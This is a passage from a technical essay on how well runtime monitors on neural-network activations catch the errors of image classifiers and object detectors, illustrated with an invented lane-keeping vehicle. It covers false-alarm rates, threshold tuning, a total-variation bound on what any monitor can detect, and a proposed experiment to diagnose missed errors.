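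The monitor also raises many false alarms on familiar images. If 68% of its alarms are justified, it raises about 12,100 in this test, and about 3,900 of them fall on right answers. The network is never right on novel images, so all 3,900 fall on the 9,300 familiar images it classified correctly, a false-alarm rate of about 42%. Even if the monitor caught all 700 errors on familiar images, only about 15% of its alarms there would be justified. These numbers show only the rough size of the problem, because they rely on averages from 54 tests, which may not match any single test.

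The choice of test also changed which monitor looked best. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall of the six when Guérin and colleagues counted errors, but not when they counted images from the added sets. A designer who compared the monitors only on how well they detected novel images could have passed over the one that missed the fewest errors.

### Box monitors in two other benchmarks

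Other groups got very different figures for box monitors. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) built 79 test sets from traffic signs and small photographs, with novel classes, noise, sensor failures, changed conditions and attacks. They tested a monitor that reads the image, a box monitor, and one that reads the output scores, and concluded that the three were "no more accurate than a random monitor".

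The box monitor's weakness was false alarms. With German traffic signs as familiar data and Belgian signs as novel data, it flagged 89% of the Belgian signs but also 61% of the German ones. With photographs as familiar data and traffic signs as novel data, it flagged 84% of the signs and 72% of the photographs. When the novel data were photographs with heavy snow or fog added, it flagged every image, altered or not. At ten images a second, a false-alarm rate of 61% means about six false alarms a second.

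Ferreira and colleagues also measured how the monitor affects the whole system on familiar images. They cancelled every answer the monitor flagged and scored the result with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a system that is always right and 0 for guessing. Adding the box monitor lowered the network's score from 0.96 to 0.64 on traffic signs and from 0.74 to 0.61 on photographs. On familiar images, the monitor therefore did more harm by cancelling right answers than good by cancelling wrong ones.

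This poor result comes from a small network, with about 100,000 parameters, and from a box drawn after the researchers had compressed the monitored layer's values to only two dimensions. Tight boxes in several layers may do better. The result still shows that a detection rate near 90% can be worthless if it is reported without the false-alarm rate.

In *Monitizer*, Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024) present a tool that tunes and compares 19 monitors. In one experiment, they tuned four of them on a digit network to detect photographs, requiring each to accept at least 70% of the familiar digits. They then tested them on other kinds of images. For these monitors, the false-alarm column gives the share of all familiar digits that each one flagged, including the few that the network got wrong.

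| Monitor | Familiar digits flagged | Photographs flagged | Japanese characters flagged | Attacked digits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9% | 0% | 1% | 16% |
| Gaussian | 29% | 99% | 91% | 76% |
| Energy score | 3% | 17% | 31% | 63% |
| ODIN (output scores) | 17% | 2% | 15% | 13% |

The box monitor raised more alarms on ordinary digits than on photographs of animals and vehicles. Azeem and colleagues searched for the settings at random, so a better search might have found better ones. They also show that good performance on one kind of unusual image is a poor predictor of performance on another. The GradNorm monitor separated digits with random noise from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.89, but its AUROC on digits with inverted colours was 0, meaning it rated practically every inverted digit as more normal than the ordinary ones.

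*Monitizer* lists the attacked digits under "wrong prediction", but an attack shifts the pixels in the direction that most disturbs the network, whereas the network's natural mistakes happen on unaltered images. The 16% therefore can't be used as the box monitor's error recall on ordinary digits, although it happens to match the 16% calculated for the on/off monitor at γ = 2.

### Where to set the threshold

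A box monitor accepts or rejects an image, but most other monitors produce a score, and the designer must choose a threshold for raising an alarm. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, so a good AUROC shows that the scores separate the two groups, but not whether a designer could find a good threshold before deployment.

Dang and colleagues tested this with three image collections, two network designs and four monitors, one of them a box monitor. They counted an answer as unsafe if it was wrong. Each test contained familiar images and one kind of threat, such as a novel class, a blur or an attack, and they tuned the thresholds on four different sets of images:

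- familiar images only;
- familiar images and examples of the threat in the test;
- familiar images and examples of eight other threats;
- familiar images and examples of all nine threats.

Thresholds worked best when tuned on familiar images and examples of the threat the monitor would face. This is unhelpful in practice, because monitors are meant to catch problems that nobody foresaw, and developers who had such examples could train the network on them. Adding a broad collection of other threats didn't make up for lacking examples of the actual one. When the threat was unknown, it was best to tune on familiar images alone, with a measure that gives equal weight to catching errors and accepting right answers.

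The measure used to set a monitor's threshold can make the monitor useless. Dang and colleagues first used the F1 score, a common choice that combines the share of errors caught with the share of alarms that are justified. In 116 of 864 experiments, it led to a threshold at which the monitor rejected every image, which they attribute to unbalanced tuning sets.

Tuning for F1 score can select a useless monitor when most images in the tuning set are errors. Suppose that 80% are errors. A monitor that always raises an alarm has an error recall of 1, and 80% of its alarms are justified, so its F1 score is 2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) = 0.89. A monitor that catches 80% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 20% has an F1 score of only 0.86. The geometric mean of error recall and the share of right answers accepted is 0 for the first monitor and 0.8 for the second. Dang and colleagues used this measure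 instead, and also tried F1 on rebalanced sets.

Research on novelty detection usually sets the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of the familiar images or right answers. This lowered error recall on all four tuning sets compared with tuning for the geometric mean. Dang and colleagues compared the methods using statistical tests over hundreds of experiments. These tests establish the direction of the difference but not its size in percentage points.

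Even the 95% convention allows far too many false alarms for a vehicle. Rejecting 5% of the right answers at ten images a second means 1,800 false alarms an hour, and Cheng considers rejecting 1% unacceptable. A vehicle's designer would have to set the threshold to reject fewer answers, which lowers error recall, so most benchmark figures describe a monitor that catches more errors than one that could be used on the road.

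### Object detectors on road images

More recent work has moved from classifiers to object detectors and from digits to road scenes. It mostly tests whether a monitor recognises an unknown object that the detector has labelled as a known one. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) gives an example in which a detector labels a giraffe as a horse with a score of 0.96.

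Their monitor, PLUM, measures how far the detector's inner features inside each object's box lie from the typical features of the known classes. It then compares this distance only with those of familiar objects whose boxes have a similar size and touch the edge of the picture in the same way, which gives a rank between 0 and 1. The giraffe gets 0.002 and a real horse 0.92, so an alarm at ranks below 0.05 catches the giraffe.

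Comparing objects by size corrects a fault in the usual single threshold. Lee and colleagues give an invented example in which familiar objects have an average distance of 10 in small boxes and 0 in large ones, unknown objects average 2 more at each size, and all distances have a standard deviation of 1. A single threshold that flags 5% of the familiar objects overall must be about 11.3. It flags 10% of the familiar objects in small boxes and none in large ones, and it catches 76% of the unknown objects in small boxes and none in large ones (calculated from their description). Separate thresholds flag 5% of the familiar objects and catch 64% of the unknown ones at each size. An average error recall can therefore hide a group of objects that the monitor never flags.

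With the BDD100K road images as familiar data, PLUM reached AUROCs of 0.951 and 0.975 on two sets of unknown objects, the highest among the compared methods that use no external model. The number of misses depends on the threshold. If the scores of familiar and unknown objects followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.951 would mean missing about 24% of the unknown objects at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about 77% at 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a detector that finds ten objects per picture and processes ten pictures a second would raise 360 false alarms an hour.

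Lee and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate stays below the chosen level at each box size if the new familiar objects are exchangeable with the reference ones. They note that this may not hold when the reference objects come from the images that trained the detector. The theorem puts no limit on misses.

Some of the misses reported for detectors are errors in the test data. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Real-time Object Detection* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025) found that up to 13% of the objects in the standard "unknown" test sets belong to known classes. If a picture in one of these sets contains a car, the detector labels it as a car, and the monitor accepts the label, the benchmark counts a miss even though the label is right.

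Suppose a monitor flags 90% of unknown objects and 5% of known ones. A benchmark labels 1,000 objects as unknown, but 130 of them are actually known. The monitor misses 87 of the 870 truly unknown objects and correctly accepts about 124 of the 130 known ones. Both groups are counted as misses, so the benchmark's miss rate is 21% (211 objects), although the true rate is 10%.

The familiar sets have the opposite fault, because some of their pictures contain unlabelled unknown objects, such as camels and penguins. Designers use these sets to choose the threshold at which the monitor flags 5% of detections. If 20 of 1,000 detections are camels that the monitor rightly flags, they use up 20 of the 50 permitted alarms. The threshold is then too loose, so the monitor misses more unknown objects than it should. Both faults make monitors look worse than they are, whereas mixing in novel images makes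 their error recall look better than it is on familiar images. Published results can contain distortions in both directions, which don't cancel predictably.

Wu and colleagues also reduced false detections before any monitor is applied. They trained the detector further on artificial images that resemble the known classes, teaching it to treat the contents of those images as background. With a YOLO detector, a fast and widely used design, this cut detections on unknown objects in the BDD100K tests by 91%. An earlier version of the work, *Mitigating Hallucinations in YOLO-based Object Detection Models* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), reported an 88% reduction from combining the further training with a monitor.

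Whether suppressing a detection helps a vehicle depends on what the unknown object is. Suppression prevents a needless stop if the detector has detected a car in a billboard, but it removes the only sign that something is on the road if the detector has labeled a deer as a dog. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a newer benchmark, separately counts the unknown objects that a system detects, overlooks, or mistakes for known ones.

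### Measuring misses on familiar roads

These detector results concern objects outside the network's list of classes. The tar seam on the invented vehicle's road is a different case, because the network misestimates an offset on a familiar kind of road. For that case, designers need the error recall on familiar images alone, at a false-alarm rate the vehicle can tolerate. The digit experiment comes closest, but it used a classifier on centred pictures of single digits. Yatbaz and colleagues tested on road images like those in training, but they used a second network trained on errors, rather than a familiarity monitor, and did not report false-alarm rates.

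Part of the gap would be easy to close. Guérin and colleagues and Dang and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could rerun their monitors on the familiar half of each test set and count the errors they miss. This would give figures for small photographs and house numbers, and at least show whether the 69% and 16% from the digits are typical.

Drives are harder to test because the order of the images matters. Ferreira and colleagues showed their monitors images in random order, since the available collections contain unrelated images. Such a test cannot show whether a monitor misses isolated frames or runs of consecutive frames, and missed runs are far more dangerous for the invented vehicle. Designers would therefore have to record complete drives with the controller and the fallback active, and count missed runs as well as missed frames.

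## Whether missed errors are visible in the activations at all

Building a better monitor, with tighter boxes or a second network trained on errors, helps only if the monitored layer's activations differ between right and wrong answers. Engineers therefore need to know how much the activations differ before deciding whether to improve the monitor or change what it reads.

### A ceiling for every monitor on a layer

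Suppose engineers run a perception network on many labelled images and record the activations *z* of one layer. They sort the records into right answers and wrong answers. The total variation distance V measures how much the two groups differ:

V = ½ × the sum, over all *z*, of | share of wrong answers with *z* − share of right answers with *z* |

In a toy example, a layer has only two activation patterns, "plain" and "odd":

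| | Plain | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90% | 10% |
| Wrong answers | 50% | 50% |

The shares differ by 0.4 in each column, so V = ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. A monitor that flags the odd pattern catches 50% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 10%, a difference of 0.4. Flagging the plain pattern gives 50% − 90% = −0.4, and flagging everything or nothing gives zero. No monitor does better than 0.4, and the same limit holds for any layer:

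error recall − false-alarm rate ≤ V

To prove this, let A be the set of activations for which a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor's error recall is the share of wrong answers whose activations are in A, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers whose activations are in A. Recall minus false-alarm rate is therefore the sum, over the activations in A, of each activation's share of the wrong answers minus its share of the right answers. This sum is largest when A contains exactly the activations with positive differences, because adding any other activation lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Each group's shares add up to 100%, so the positive and negative differences cancel. The positive differences therefore add up to V, which is half the sum of the absolute differences.

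This is the inequality that Granese and colleagues proved for whole pictures, applied to one layer. They also showed that a monitor can reach the limit if it knows both distributions exactly, which no real monitor does.

If V is 0.4 and the designers allow a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor can catch at most 41% of the errors, and it may catch far fewer. In the toy layer, a monitor with 1% false alarms can flag only a tenth of the odd patterns, chosen at random because they are all alike, so it catches 5% of the errors. V is also 0.4 in a layer where the odd pattern accounts for 1% of the right answers and 41% of the wrong ones, but a monitor there can catch 41% of the errors at the same false-alarm rate.

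The hypothetical vehicle's monitor must catch 99.97% of errors to limit silent errors to one in 1,000 hours. Even with false alarms on 1% of right answers, V would have to be about 0.99, so the activations of right and wrong answers would hardly overlap.

Engineers can measure a lower limit for V by training a classifier to distinguish the two groups, as *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) does with real and synthetic data. If the classifier's error rate is R on equal numbers from each group, then V ≥ 1 − 2R. For a monitor, 1 − 2R equals the share of errors caught minus the false-alarm rate, so every monitor test provides such a limit. The strictest digit monitor of 2018 caught 69% of the errors with 6.9% false alarms, so V is at least about 0.62 for its layer. Some of the digit network's errors are therefore visible in the activations. A poor result doesn't prove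 that V is small, because a better monitor might exist.

### Empty corners

A monitor can miss an error because its abstraction of the activations is too coarse. Suppose we plot the values of two neurons for each input, and the right answers form two tight clusters, one at the bottom left and one at the top right. A single box around both clusters also covers the empty space between them, so a monitor that uses this box accepts a wrong answer that falls there.

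In an example from Wu and colleagues, a small network correctly assigns four inputs to class 1, with values (0.078, 0.062), (0.222, 0.162), (0.69, 0.61) and (0.79, 0.71). It wrongly assigns two others to class 1, with values (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). A single box around the four correctly classified inputs also contains both errors, but two boxes, one around the first two of these inputs and one around the last two, contain neither.

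Their monitor returns "uncertain" when an input falls into boxes of both right and wrong answers, and they also use this verdict to test the network itself. If the overlap disappears when they shrink the boxes, the boxes were too coarse. If it remains, they conclude that the network does not separate its right answers from its wrong ones, and that adding a monitor cannot change this.

On handwritten digits, finer clustering removed the overlap in most cases. The monitors still accepted nearly all the correctly labelled digits until the clusters became very small, so the boxes had contained a lot of empty space. For four of the ten digits, clustering did not change the monitor's performance.

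The overlap's disappearance is weaker evidence of separability than it looks, because any two sets of distinct points stop overlapping if every point gets its own tiny box, even if the dots and crosses are thoroughly mixed. A convincing test would need new images that weren't used to draw the boxes.

### Room for new right answers

In another drawing, the dots form one clump and the box fits them tightly, with a cross just outside it. New images keep producing dots slightly beyond the edge, which raise false alarms, so the designers enlarge the box, and it then includes the cross. Cheng and colleagues describe a box monitor that extends each neuron's range by a small buffer δ. If the recorded values run from 0.30 to 0.52 and δ is 0.05, an error with the value 0.55 no longer raises an alarm. On/off monitors have the same problem when their designers raise γ.

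In the digit experiment, the monitor missed 37 of 119 errors at γ = 0 and 100 at γ = 2. Raising γ can only remove alarms, so the loosening caused 63 of the 100 misses. It also removed 643 of 684 false alarms (both figures calculated from the paper's table).

The other 37 errors produced on/off patterns identical to those of correctly classified training images, so no stricter setting of that monitor could catch them. The neurons' exact values may still separate some of these errors from correct classifications.

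Loosening is a fault of the monitor only if another monitor on the same layer could catch more errors without raising more false alarms. Otherwise, the activations for right and wrong answers lie close together, and the designers must choose between missed errors and needless stops.

### Distinctions that the layer has lost

In the last drawing, the crosses lie among the dots, some exactly on top of them. Tighter boxes, curved boundaries and more training data for the monitor cannot separate the crosses from the dots.

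Suppose the monitored layer of the invented vehicle's network keeps only the position of the strongest stripe. The layer's activations are then the same when the vehicle is on the centre line beside the shining seam as when it is 1.5 metres to the right of a real line.

At this moment V can still be large. The vehicle is almost never 1.5 metres off the line in normal operation, so when these activations occur, the estimate is nearly always wrong, and a monitor based on operating data could flag them with few false alarms. As the vehicle approaches the seam, the estimate falls to zero and the activations become those of ordinary driving on the centre line. A monitor on that layer could then catch the error only by also raising alarms during nearly all normal driving.

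Studies of invariance show that late layers do lose such distinctions. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed images with entirely different content that gave a network identical output values for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trace this partly to cross-entropy, the usual training objective for classifiers, which rewards predicting the label but not retaining everything in the image that bears on it. If the brightest long stripe in the training images is always the centre line, a lane-keeping network can fit them without learning to distinguish paint from tar. Jacobsen and colleagues propose an additional training term that discourages a network from leaving relevant information unused, which changes the network itself, something a monitor cannot do.

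In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested ten image-recognition networks using synthetic images that had nearly the same activations as natural images at a chosen layer. People sorted the images into 16 categories. They could usually recognise the synthetic images when the match was at an early layer. When the match was at one of the latest layers, their answers were close to guessing, but the networks still gave the synthetic images the same labels as the originals.

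Both studies used deliberately constructed inputs, so they show that very different images can share activations but not how often this happens with ordinary road images.

Feather and colleagues also point out that when a feedforward network gives two inputs the same activations at one layer, no later layer can recover the difference. So V can stay the same or fall from one layer to the next, but it can't rise. In networks with connections that skip layers, this holds at the points where all the branches rejoin. The best possible monitor on an earlier layer is therefore at least as good as the best possible monitor on a later one, but the earlier layer's many low-level details make a good monitor harder to build.

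Wu and colleagues found that the best layer varies. The output layer was a good choice on digits, but on pictures of clothing the fourth-to-last layer usually worked better than the last three. *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"* (2026) describes a small classifier that uses features from early, middle and deep layers instead of choosing one. It looks for silent failures in cancer segmentation, the outlining of tumours in scans.

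### What networks retain about their own errors

A classifier calculates its scores from the activations of its second-to-last layer, so those activations contain at least as much information about errors as the scores do. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how much more they contain. They tested ImageNet classifiers on 77 sets of altered or unusually difficult images. The table gives the average AUROC for separating right from wrong answers for three of the networks.

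| Measure | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY, the new method | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On ViT-B/16, neither distance did better than guessing, although the layer they were computed from contained enough information to reach an AUROC of 0.854. A familiarity monitor can therefore miss errors that are visible in its own layer, because distance from the training data is the wrong thing to measure.

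CANARY combines the highest score, which is one number calculated from 768 activation values, with a distance measure. To calculate the distance, it removes the 512 directions in which the activations vary most, then measures how far an image lies from correctly classified training images of the predicted class in the remaining directions. The gains were small, between 0.001 and 0.009 in the table. Shin and Kim conclude that the score already contains most of what distance measures capture about the classes. They also state that CANARY cannot detect a confident error when the image is typical of the wrong class, though they believe this applies to only some of the difficult images.

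Their figures also give a lower limit for V, because the AUROC can be at most 1 − (1 − V)²/2. On ordinary ImageNet images, the highest scores of two versions of ViT-B/16 had AUROCs of 0.878 and 0.865, so V is at least 0.51 and 0.48 (calculated from these figures). This means at least roughly half of the distance that a perfect monitor would need is there. The small gains from CANARY suggest that the rest is hard to find in this layer, but they don't prove that it is missing.

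Some kinds of object detector error are easier to detect from the activations than others. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) compared two programs that estimate which of a detector's outputs are wrong, one using only the outputs and the boxes around objects, and the other also using the detector's internal features. Overall, the internal features helped in 15 of 16 test conditions. They helped in all 16 for misplaced boxes, duplicates and boxes around background, but in only two for wrong labels. A lane offset is a position, so the result for misplaced boxes is mildly encouraging for the invented vehicle, although the counts do not show how large the gains were.

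Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can give a wrong answer even when their activations contain evidence of the right one. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) asked two such models about the colour, material or shape of objects and trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to find evidence of the correct answer. They estimate that this evidence was present in 84.4% of one model's errors and 70.0% of the other's, with conservative lower limits of 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the models' attention to the object in question corrected errors with this evidence at twice the rate of errors without it. The probe cannot serve as a monitor because it needs the correct answer and the object's location, but the results show that most of these errors did not come from lost information.

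Results from text-only language models are mixed. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) recovered both the model's answer and the correct answer from the activations, and simple probes could detect when the model was wrong. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected corruption with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five models tested, but it predicted the models' failures at close to chance. Activations can therefore show clearly that something is unusual without showing whether the answer is wrong.

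### When a wrong answer is truly familiar

An image may not contain enough information to determine the right answer. For example, where road workers have painted a new line beside a faded old one, a picture may not show which line is valid. If the network always follows the left line and is right half the time, its activations are the same when it is right as when it is wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which studies classifiers that may decline to answer, separates this irreducible noise from the error caused by ranking answers badly by confidence. Better ranking reduces only the ranking error.

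A monitor can still flag ambiguous pictures with few false alarms per error caught. If the network is wrong on half of such pictures, flagging them all raises one false alarm for each error. The ratio is much worse when errors share their activations with many right answers. If the network is wrong once in 1,000 times with a given activation pattern, flagging that pattern raises 999 false alarms for each error. A familiarity monitor accepts both kinds of error because it records which patterns occurred with right answers, not how often the same patterns occurred with wrong ones. A monitor trained on errors could learn to flag the ambiguous pictures.

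Wrong training labels cause a different problem. Suppose the people who labelled the invented vehicle's images sometimes measured its offset from the seam instead of the centre line. The network learns to follow the seam, and its answers agree with the labels. Developers who leave misclassified images out of the monitor's record will therefore keep these, and the record will include following the seam as correct behaviour. A monitor trained on errors will also learn to classify it as correct. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the developers count the error as a success, and it doesn't lower the measured error recall. The layer may still distinguish paint from tar, so the remedy is to correct the labels, for example with a separate position sensor.

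### An experiment to tell the causes apart

For a particular perception network, engineers could find out why the monitor misses errors by changing one thing at a time:

1. Record drives with an independent measurement of the vehicle's position, and save the images and the activations of every layer. Mark each frame as right or wrong under the 0.2-metre bound.
2. Divide the drives into a fitting half and a test half. Dividing by frame would put nearly identical pictures in both halves and make every method look better than it is.
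3. Run the monitor on the test drives as it would run in service, and collect the errors it misses.
4. Remove any enlargement, such as γ or δ, and run it again. Errors that now raise an alarm were missed because of the loosening.
5. Train a flexible classifier on the fitting drives to separate right from wrong answers using the same layer. Set its threshold to give the original monitor's false-alarm rate. Any missed errors that it catches were visible, so the abstraction was too coarse or measured the wrong thing.
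6. Train similar classifiers on earlier layers and on the images. Errors that only these can catch point to a distinction that the monitored layer has lost.

If an error appears in both step 4 and step 5, a better abstraction would have made the loosening unnecessary. If no classifier catches an error, the picture may lack the information, in which case the vehicle needs another sensor. The classifiers may also be too weak or have had too few errors to learn from. At the invented vehicle's error rate, collecting 100 separate runs of errors for each half would take about 280 hours of driving.

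Veikherman and colleagues' method takes into account that the probe may be weak. They run it on the original pictures and on versions in which the relevant object is harder to see, for example because it is blurred. Suppose the probe finds no evidence in the activations for 15% of the errors, and for 60% of the same errors after blurring. If it fails at least as often on pictures that left no evidence in the activations as on the blurred ones, then at most 0.15/0.60 = 25% of the errors lack evidence, and at least 75% are visible in principle. For the lane-keeping network, engineers could blur the true centre line and train the probe to look for its position.

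Engineers who already suspect a particular confusion can test for it without waiting for errors. They could photograph the road from the centre line while the seam is shining, and again from 1.5 metres to the right of a real line on a stretch without a seam, then compare the activations layer by layer. Feather and colleagues judged their matches against pairs of randomly chosen images, but a stricter comparison here would be two ordinary pictures taken from the same position. If a layer's activations for the seam and the real line differ no more than its activations for those two pictures, the layer has probably lost the distinction. If they differ clearly at an earlier layer, the engineers should put the monitor there.
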